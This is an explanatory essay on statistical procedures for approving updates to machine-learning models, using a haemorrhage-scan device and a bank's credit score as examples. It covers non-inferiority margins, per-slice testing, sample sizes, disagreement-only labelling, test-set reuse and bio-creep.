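Drug regulators have long used non-inferiority tests. Under the European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), a new treatment passes if the whole 95% confidence interval for its difference from the old one lies on the better side of the margin, which is the largest tolerated loss. Researchers must fix the margin before the trial. If they aim to show that a new drug is nearly as good as an old one, they must also justify the margin by what the loss would mean for patients. If no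 feasible trial could rule out a loss that matters, the agency wants researchers to say so and advises against setting "an arbitrary achievable margin".

The maker of the scan device should choose its tolerance in the same way. If its customers see 1,000 haemorrhages a year, a tolerance of two percentage points allows up to 20 more of them to wait in the ordinary reading queue. Doctors can judge whether that is acceptable, and the number of scans the maker has is irrelevant to that judgment. The agency also refuses to accept a wider margin at the planning stage on the basis of expected benefits, so the expectation that the next version will be faster would be a poor argument for one.

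### The procedure, and why every slice must pass

Zhang and colleagues set out the following procedure:

1. The developer keeps an exact copy of the incumbent. Before the final test, it fixes the slices, the scores, the tolerance for each slice and the acceptable risk of error.
2. It trains and compares candidates on development data, chooses one and freezes it.
3. It runs the incumbent and the candidate on the same fresh cases and keeps the results in pairs.
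4. It applies a non-inferiority test to every slice. If the candidate passes them all, the developer may release it. If it fails any, the incumbent stays in use and the attempt ends.
5. It records the version, the test, the sample sizes and the outcome, including failures.

A developer who fixes a version that failed the final test has to start a new attempt with new data, unless the original plan included a valid method for testing in stages. Reusing the same data would gradually turn the final test into another round of development.

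This procedure does not need the usual correction for multiple tests, which makes each test stricter, because a candidate must pass on every slice to be released. Suppose a candidate loses more than the tolerance on children's scans. A valid 5% test on those scans will pass it at most 5% of the time, and the results for other slices cannot raise its chance of release. The overall risk therefore stays at or below 5% however many slices there are, even if their results are related. The FDA's *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022) gives the same reason for drugs that must succeed on every measure: there is "only one path that leads to a successful outcome". A correction is necessary when success on any one of several measures would be enough.

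Testing on more slices makes a good candidate more likely to fail by chance. As the FDA points out, a good candidate with an 80% chance of passing each of two independent tests has a 64% chance of passing both. With eight such tests, the chance of passing all of them is 17%, and the developer would need enough data for a 97% chance on each to bring it back to 80%. The FDA doesn't allow drug companies to compensate by loosening the individual tests.

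Zhang and colleagues simulated both effects with 512 cases per slice and 20,000 trials per setting. Their bad candidate lost 0.022 on one slice, slightly more than the tolerance of 0.02, and gained 0.08 on all the others. Their good candidate gained 0.01 on every slice.

| Share of trials that ended in release | 1 slice | 8 slices | 32 slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad candidate, point estimate | 41.2% | 40.6% | 40.9% |
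| Bad candidate, no detected harm | 92.7% | 98.9% | 99.7% |
| Bad candidate, non-inferiority | 2.9% | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Good candidate, non-inferiority | 96.0% | 69.4% | 23.9% |

The no-detected-harm rule got worse with more slices because the researchers applied the usual correction to it, which made harm harder to detect in each slice. The contrast is so large partly because the bad candidate barely exceeded the tolerance, and any of the rules would catch a much worse one more often. Correcting the non-inferiority tests as well would have been a mistake, because with eight slices it would have cut the good candidate's chance of release from 69.4% to 15.7%. With more data, at 2,048 cases per slice, the good candidate almost always passed, even with 32 slices.

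The 5% limit applies to the probability that a bad candidate passes, not the probability that a released candidate is bad. Suppose a developer tests 100 good and 100 bad candidates like these on 32 slices of 512 cases. On average, about 24 good ones and 2.6 bad ones pass, so roughly a tenth of the released versions are bad. A developer with too little data therefore rejects many good updates and has less reason to trust the ones that pass.

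### Searching for a candidate that passes

A developer can also make a valid test unreliable by running it on many candidates. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly worse than the tolerance allowed, and released any that passed an ordinary 5% test. At least one passed in 97.5% of trials. When they divided the 5% by the number of candidates, testing each at 0.05%, the figure fell to 3.0%. The simulated candidates' results were independent, whereas real candidates usually resemble one another, so the effect would probably be smaller in practice. The simplest solution is to compare any number of candidates on the development data and run the final test on only one.

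The search can include partial updates, whose parameters lie between those of the old version and the new one. In another simulation, a full update improved seven slices but harmed the eighth. When the developer moved all the parameters by the same proportion, the released versions kept 11% of the full update's average gain. Moving two parts of the model by different amounts kept 42%, with no harmful releases in 4,000 trials. Zhang and colleagues built this example so that the harm came from one part, and harm in real models may rarely be confined in this way.

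They also tried the procedure on real images of handwritten digits, treating each of the ten digits as a slice with a tolerance of three points. All ten attempts ended with the incumbent still in use. In five of them, the candidates averaged 95.4% accuracy against the incumbent's 94.8%, but the final test had only 35 to 37 images of each digit. With so few images and such a cautious test, a candidate had to score about 38 points higher than the incumbent on every digit. On digits where the incumbent was already right more than 90% of the time, even a perfect candidate would have failed. The runs confirm that the fallback works but include no example of a real update passing.

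### How many cases each slice needs

That cautious test uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound that assumes only that the cases are independent and representative and that each case's difference in score lies between −1 and 1. A candidate passes if

D̂ − √(2 · ln(20)/n) ≥ −ε

where n is the number of cases in the slice. If the two versions score exactly the same and the tolerance is two points, n must be at least 2 · ln(20)/0.02², or about 15,000.

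The number is so large because the bound allows for the possibility that the versions disagree on almost everything. Usually they agree on most cases, and when both are right or both are wrong the difference is exactly zero. According to *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), the standard deviation of the paired difference is therefore √d, where d is the share of cases on which exactly one version is right. (This holds when the versions are equally accurate.) With a normal approximation, the candidate passes if

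D̂ − 1.645 · √(d/n) ≥ −ε

If d is 4% and the versions again score the same, n must be at least 1.645² × 0.04/0.02², or about 270. The following sizes all assume a two-point tolerance and equal scores:

| Method | What it assumes about the versions | Cases per slice |
|---|---|---|
| General bound | Nothing beyond the limits on each difference | 14,979 |
| Normal approximation, different cases for each version | Both are right 92.5% of the time | 939 for each version |
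| Normal approximation, same cases | They disagree on 10% of cases | 677 |
| Normal approximation, same cases | They disagree on 4% of cases | 271 |

Evidence from the old version helps when both versions are tested on the same scans. If the maker relies on the old version's score of 92.5% on last year's scans, it has to compare two uncertain figures. Running the old version again on the new scans means that each scan's difficulty affects both versions and largely cancels out. This takes little extra work because the same labels can be used to score both versions.

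A sample of 271 is still too small for most purposes. At this size, a candidate fails if it scores at all lower than the incumbent, which will happen about half the time even if the two are equally good. To give an equally good candidate an 80% chance of passing, the maker needs about 620 cases if the two versions disagree on 4% of them, and 1,550 if they disagree on 10%. The normal approximation is also unreliable at 271 cases, because at 4% disagreement the maker can expect only about 11 disagreements. *The aggregation paradox for statistical rankings and nonparametric tests* gives about 20 disagreements as the level below which statisticians calculate exact probabilities for the standard test of paired proportions.

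On the 800 scans from older scanners, the retrained device and its predecessor disagreed 80 times but were equally accurate. The lower bound on the difference in accuracy is −1.8 points, so the retrained device passes at a tolerance of two points. It fails under the drug regulators' convention, which uses 1.96 instead of 1.645 and lowers the bound to −2.2 points. Neither version of the test checks whether individual decisions stayed the same, so a maker that promised not to change decisions on these scans also needs Usama and Qadir's count of out-of-scope changes.

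If the measure is sensitivity, only scans with a haemorrhage count. If one scan in 50 shows a haemorrhage, the maker needs 31,000 scans to get 620 that do, and as many again for each slice of the data that doesn't overlap with the others. Several scans may also come from the same patient. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, provide a non-inferiority test for such data and find that methods that ignore the grouping understate the uncertainty. If each patient contributes three scans and results from the same patient have a correlation of 0.5, the maker needs twice as many scans as the formula suggests.

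### Labelling only the disagreements

Nobody needs to label the cases on which the two versions agree, because those cases contribute nothing to the difference in performance. Balachandran's DISCERN method uses this fact when the versions disagree too often for approval without labels. The company then labels a random sample of the disagreements and gives each sampled case extra weight to represent the ones it left out.

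For example, suppose the old and new versions of the scan device disagree on 400 of 10,000 scans, and radiologists label a random 200 of those 400 instead of all 10,000. The new version is right on 90 and the old version on 110. Each labelled scan represents two disagreements, so the new version makes an estimated 40 fewer correct decisions per 10,000 scans, a drop in accuracy of 0.4 percentage points.

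Balachandran tested the method mostly on image and document classifiers, and on some small language models. For harmless updates that changed too many decisions to pass without labels, DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels at a one-point tolerance, compared with 2,906 when every case was labelled. It raised the alarm within 5,000 cases in 651 of the 660 runs where the update had lowered accuracy by at least two points, and never did so for an update that had not lowered accuracy. Like Usama and Qadir's bound, DISCERN's confidence bounds stay valid however often staff check the results.

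The guarantee fails if staff choose cases to label because the outcome already looks bad, for instance after a complaint from a doctor. They may use any information available beforehand, including another model's guess about which disagreements look suspicious. The basic method also covers only measures that depend on the final decision. Two credit-scoring models can lead to the same approvals but assign different default probabilities, so agreement on approvals doesn't show that they are equally well calibrated. Balachandran offers an extension for some such measures. When the mix of cases changed in sudden bursts, the intervals missed the true running average in 15.9% of runs instead of the intended 5% or less. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 cases reduced this to 6.5%.

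DISCERN would save radiologists a lot of work, but it would help the bank much less with approval decisions, because the bank has no outcomes to use as labels for applicants the incumbent refused.

### When the incumbent's approval carries over

Passing a non-inferiority test shows that the candidate is not much worse than the incumbent. To conclude that the candidate is also good enough, the maker has to rely on the evidence that the incumbent was. Suppose a notified body approved an incumbent that had detected 94 of 100 haemorrhages, a result consistent with a true rate as low as 87%. If the test allows the candidate to be up to two percentage points worse, the candidate's true rate could be as low as 85%, well below the observed 94%.

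Faults in the original evidence carry over too. If the first test contained no children's scans and both versions miss most haemorrhages in children, comparing them on that test will show no loss. Careless labelling in the new test can also help a worse version pass. When a tenth of the labels are wrong at random, the expected difference between the versions shrinks by a fifth, so a true loss of 2.5 points appears as 2.0 on average. The European Medicines Agency warns that such defects make treatments look more alike than they are. This usually makes it harder to show that a new drug is better, but it can help the drug pass a non-inferiority trial.

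The agency is also concerned about the constancy assumption, which is that the old treatment still works as well as it did in earlier trials. The equivalent assumption for the scan device can fail if hospitals change their scanning protocol. If the incumbent's sensitivity has dropped from 94% to 80% and the candidate's is also 80%, the candidate passes even though neither device is adequate.

Musgrove, Radtke and Haddad (2023), in *Discordant pair analysis for sample efficient model evaluation*, show how misleading an old figure can be. Their employer, Medtronic, had updated a model that screens recordings from implanted heart monitors for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. The two versions disagreed on only 307 of 4,302 recordings, so experts labelled just those. The researchers took the old version's specificity from an earlier study, 72.7%, and adjusted it for the disagreements.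 This gave the new version a specificity of 87.5%, an apparent gain of 14.8 points.

Musgrove and colleagues then had experts label all 1,372 recordings in a second new dataset. The new version's specificity was 88.9%, close to the estimate, but the old version's was 81.4%, so the new version was better by only 7.5 points. The lower confidence limit from the first analysis, 83.9%, was 11.2 points above the old version's earlier figure but only 2.5 points above the newly measured one. They acknowledge that changes in the patients or in how experts label recordings can make the old figures unsuitable.

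A maker that labels every case in a paired test can detect this problem at no extra cost, because the test also measures how well the incumbent performs now. If the incumbent's performance is clearly below the figure in the original approval, the maker should stop relying on that approval and test the candidate against the original requirement. Labelling only the cases on which the two versions disagree saves money but removes this check, because both can be wrong when they agree. A maker that does this should therefore also label a random sample of the cases on which they agree. To measure sensitivity, that sample has to include enough scans that neither version flagged, because any haemorrhages that both versions missed will be among them.

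## Using the same test data for successive updates

Labelled scans are expensive, so the maker of the scan device may want to use one good test set for every update. Running the retrained device on last year's scans gives a new measurement of the retrained model, unlike quoting an old result. But the measurement may overstate the new version's performance, because earlier results on the same scans influenced what the developers built.

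### Why a test set wears out

Some of the flattery comes from picking a winner. Suppose two candidates are exactly as good as the incumbent, and chance makes each one's measured gain either +1 or −1 point with equal probability. The better-looking candidate shows +1 unless both came out at −1, which happens a quarter of the time. Its average measured gain is therefore 0.75 − 0.25, or half a point, although its true gain is zero. Sunaryono states the general rule as

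E[max Δ̂(c)] ≥ max E[Δ̂(c)]

where Δ̂(c) is the measured gain of candidate c, E is the average over all the test sets the developer might have drawn, and max picks the best candidate. With ten equally good candidates and independent, normally distributed errors of one point, the winner looks about 1.5 points better than it is. With 100 candidates it looks 2.5 points better.

Developers who fix all their candidate models before testing can correct for the number of candidates. The correction is harder when they design each version after seeing how the last one scored. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) explains that the usual confidence interval assumes the model is independent of the test data. This assumption no longer holds once the first result influences a design decision.

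*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an extreme example from machine-learning competitions, where entrants submit predictions and see their scores on hidden labels. An entrant submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no guesses, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and takes a majority vote among them on each case. Each of these lists agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines these small advantages. With 4,000 hidden labels, the vote would score roughly 61%, but it would be right only half the time on any other cases.

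Developers can learn from a test set even if they see only whether each update passed. Feng, Pennello and colleagues (2022), in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse*, simulated a developer who started with the best possible model, so every change made it worse. The developer tried 50 changes on the same 100 test cases and, whenever one passed, moved the same parameter further in the same direction. Each test had a nominal error rate of 10%, but in 75% of the simulations at least one inferior version passed. By the end, the tests indicated that the AUC had risen by at least 0.02, although it had fallen by 0.025 on average.

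### Overfitting in practice

Real developers rarely behave like this, and the damage is often smaller. Blum and Hardt examined 1,785 submissions by 200 teams to a competition on predicting photo quality. The public scores came from 3,600 cases, and the organisers kept another 8,400 private for the final ranking. The teams' top entries did slightly better on the private cases than on the public ones, by an amount that chance could explain. If the teams had overfitted to the public cases, these entries should have done worse on the private ones.

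Blum and Hardt suggest one reason is that many people look at a test score only to check whether their latest model clearly beats their previous best, so they learn little from small fluctuations. This is reassuring, but the evidence comes from one competition with thousands of test cases and limits on how often a team could submit. A maker with 100 haemorrhage scans has much less protection.

Sunaryono's experiments, which did not involve repeated feedback, give some idea of how much choosing the best-scoring candidate inflates its measured gain. Across 1,064 decisions, each among up to 173 candidates, the winner's measured gain exceeded its true gain by an average of only a third of a point. This still mattered because many of the gains were tiny. A finer search of 11,249 candidates raised the share of accepted updates that were no real improvement only from 19.1% to 19.5%, probably because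 most of the extra candidates were near-copies of the others.

### Limiting what developers learn

The simplest remedy is to collect new test data for every attempt, as Zhang and colleagues require after a failure. When that is too slow or expensive, whoever holds the test data can limit what the developers learn about it. The FDA asks device makers to explain in their change plans how they will keep developers from learning too much about reused data, and several methods could do this.

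Dwork and colleagues propose a reusable holdout, a program that stands between the developer and the test set:

1. The developer submits a model, and the program compares its score on the training data with its score on the test data.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold, such as one percentage point, the program returns the training score, which the developer already had.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the test score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
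4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The program also adds noise to the threshold so that no answer depends much on any single test case. A developer whose models do not overfit can ask a very large number of questions, because most answers only confirm what the training data showed.

Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It reports a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Its accuracy guarantee covers only the best score so far, so the developer never learns how a weaker version scored. The guarantee also assumes a single developer. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), a follow-up to the Ladder paper, calculates that the number of test cases needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds and with the inverse cube of the error, so halving the error takes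 about eight times as many cases. Two teams at a bank that share a test set and exchange results should count as two accounts.

The strictest option is to tell developers only whether an update passed. After 20 such answers, a developer could have tested any of 2²⁰ − 1 different versions, depending on the sequence of passes and failures. If the test set is large enough to measure all of them accurately at once, it makes no difference which ones the developer builds. For N possible versions and an error of at most ε, with 95% probability, Hoeffding's inequality requires

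n ≥ ln(2N/0.05) / (2ε²)

With ε set at five percentage points, this formula and the published ones for the other two methods give the following numbers of test cases:

| What the developer sees | 20 versions | 1,000 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing until all versions are fixed | 1,340 | 2,120 |
| Pass or fail after each version | 3,500 | 139,000 |
| The Ladder's announcements | 240,000 | 350,000 |
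| Answers from the reusable holdout, with a budget of one | 4.5 million | 6.9 million |

These guarantees cover the worst case and use generous constants, so smaller test sets would often be enough. Still, they suggest that the Ladder and the reusable holdout suit competitions with very many submissions better than a device with a few updates a year. If the developer is told only whether each update passed or failed, testing 20 updates takes fewer than three times as many cases as testing 20 versions fixed in advance. But a developer whose update fails on children's scans learns only that it failed, and has to find the fault with other data.

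All of these methods assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the model will face. Test loans from 2026 will gradually become less representative of the bank's new applications, however carefully the bank protects the test data.

### An error budget for a series of updates

A maker also wants to limit the chance of ever approving a bad update. It might set that limit at 5% for a series of ten updates. If the developers adapt each update to earlier pass-or-fail results, there are 1,023 versions they might test, so dividing the 5% by ten is not enough. Dividing it by 1,023 is safe, but that leaves about 0.005% for each test, and few good updates would pass.

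Feng and colleagues, several of whom worked at the FDA, reduce this drawback by moving an update's share of the 5% budget to later tests once the update passes. This is valid because the budget limits the chance of approving at least one bad update. Approving a good update uses none of that chance, and if the update was bad, the error has already happened and its probability was already counted.

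Allowing for the similarity between versions reduces the correction for reusing test data further. A model retrained on mostly the same data makes mostly the same mistakes, so its test partly repeats the previous one. In the paper's most powerful method, the developer writes down an exact updating plan in advance, such as refitting the credit score every quarter with the same inputs. The procedure runs these planned versions in the background without releasing them or revealing their results. The closer the real versions stay to the plan, the smaller the correction they need.

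In a simulation with 800 test cases, 15 possible updates and a total error limit of 10%, developers mostly proposed real improvements. On average, the plain division approved two updates, recycling alone 4.5, and the method with a written plan 5.5. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the written plan and 0.75 with the plain division. The methods ranked in the same order on intensive-care records, used to predict dangerous falls in blood pressure, but the differences were smaller because the model improved quickly at the start and then levelled off.

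A bank could reuse the same test data for successive updates without much trouble, since it already retrains its models on a schedule. It would have to fix the number of tests in advance and not look at the scores when an update fails.

### Choosing and judging on separate folds

When a developer has only one set of labelled data, using it both to choose the best candidate update and to test that candidate tends to overstate the gain. Sunaryono's acceptance rule, BRIDGE, addresses this by splitting the data into three folds and testing on each fold a candidate chosen using the other two. The developer pools the test results and resamples them 20,000 times to estimate how much the gain might vary by chance. The update passes only if the gain exceeds half a percentage point in at least 95% of the resamples.

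Sunaryono compared this with accepting every update that scored higher on the data used to choose it, and checked both rules on separate data:

| | 11 new datasets | 12 clinical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| False improvements among accepted updates, simple rule | 19.1% | 20.0% |
| The same, BRIDGE | 1.1% | 0% |
| Useful updates accepted per 100 decisions, simple rule | 59.5 | 62.4 |
| The same, BRIDGE | 24.9 | 49.9 |

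An update counts as useful here if its true gain exceeds half a point. BRIDGE rejected 58% of the useful updates that the simple rule accepted on the new datasets, and 20% on the clinical tasks. A developer can propose a rejected update again once it has more data, but patients or borrowers have to wait for the improvement.

Most of the benefit came from refusing small, uncertain gains rather than from using separate folds. When Sunaryono used the same data for choosing and judging but kept the resampling and the half-point margin, the rate of false improvements on the new datasets was 2.7%, and the difference from BRIDGE could have been due to chance.

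The 0% clinical result is also weaker than it appears. The 12 tasks came from only six sources, and all the simple rule's false improvements came from two of them, both health surveys. When Sunaryono treated each source, rather than each task, as the unit of analysis, the reduction was not statistically significant (p = 0.17). An earlier run on the same tasks with a different performance measure failed one of the study's own criteria. The accepted updates also raised the number of patients flagged from 98 to 386 per 1,000, adding about 91 correct flags and 197 false alarms. This is a gain only if one correct flag is worth more than about 2.2 false alarms, and Sunaryono assumed it was worth four.

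Sunaryono's formal guarantee, an upper limit of 3.56% on the rate of false improvements, covers artificial tasks drawn independently from one population, but not a series of updates to one model, which Sunaryono leaves to future work. Even if a bank collected new data for each update and 1.1% of its accepted updates were false improvements, the chance of at least one false improvement in 20 accepted updates would be about 20%. If the bank reused the same three folds each time, its developers would learn about all of them, and the separation would gradually lose its value.

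### Bio-creep

Using new test data for every update would prevent the loss of reliability that comes from reuse, but the device's performance could still decline. Suppose the scan device detects 94% of haemorrhages and the non-inferiority test allows each update to detect up to one percentage point fewer than the previous version. Ten updates could then lower detection to 84%, even if every measurement were perfect and every update passed. Out of 1,000 haemorrhages a year, the device would miss 160 instead of 60.

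Drug researchers use the term "bio-creep" for when a series of new drugs, each shown to be nearly as good as the last, ends with one that hardly works. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, applied the term to learned models and simulated several approval policies. Most required an update to be no more than five points worse than a reference version on sensitivity and specificity, and better on at least one. The policies differed in which version was used as the reference.

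In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse than the current version on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated. In another, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then switched between declining and improving every ten rounds. An approval is bad if the approved version fails the standard when compared with any version approved earlier.

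| Reference version | Steady decline: final specificity | Rise and fall: final specificity | Rise and fall: bad approvals in the worst 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original stays in use) | 78.7% | 69.7% | 0 |
| Latest approved version | 71.9% | 80.1% | 0.02 |
| Original version | 77.8% | 74.9% | 6.3 |
| Every approved version, with an error budget | 78.1% | 79.9% | 0 |

Comparing each update with the latest version allowed performance to decline gradually, with sensitivity and specificity falling by about the same amount. Comparing each update with the original version prevented this decline, but the original is a poor standard once the device has improved. In the second simulation, the original had a specificity of about 70%, so a version that had reached 80% could be replaced by a much worse one that still outperformed the original.

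Comparing each new version with the original also takes more test cases as the allowance runs out. If the device may fall two points below the original in total and has already lost 1.5, the next version has half a point left. The number of cases needed is proportional to the inverse square of that margin, so showing that a version as good as the current one is within the limit takes about 16 times as many cases as it did at the start. The maker must also keep the original in working order and run it on current scans.

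The last policy in the table requires an update to pass against every previously approved version. Its error budget limits the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any window of 15 rounds, which is nearly four years for a credit-scoring model retrained every quarter. Each test's share of the budget becomes available again when the test leaves the window. With an unlimited window, the budget would eventually run out and the maker could approve no more updates.

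This protection delays good updates. When every proposal improved both measures by four points, specificity averaged 75.3% over the 20 rounds under this policy and 77.0% when updates only had to pass a comparison with the latest version. Both policies reached about 80% by the end. A variant that adds to the budget whenever a version proves clearly superior averaged 75.7%.

The guarantees in Feng and colleagues' 2019 paper assume that the population stays the same, or at least that a version that is better now will still be better later. In a simulation where the proposed updates were worse on average but better in some periods, the strictest policy approved some of them during those periods. Specificity averaged 68.7%, compared with 71.1% for the unchanged original. A credit score could get worse in the same way if a version that works well in a boom replaces one that works better in a recession.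 Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could do a full review every couple of years and leave the updates in between to an automatic policy. The bank's review should include loans from the last downturn.
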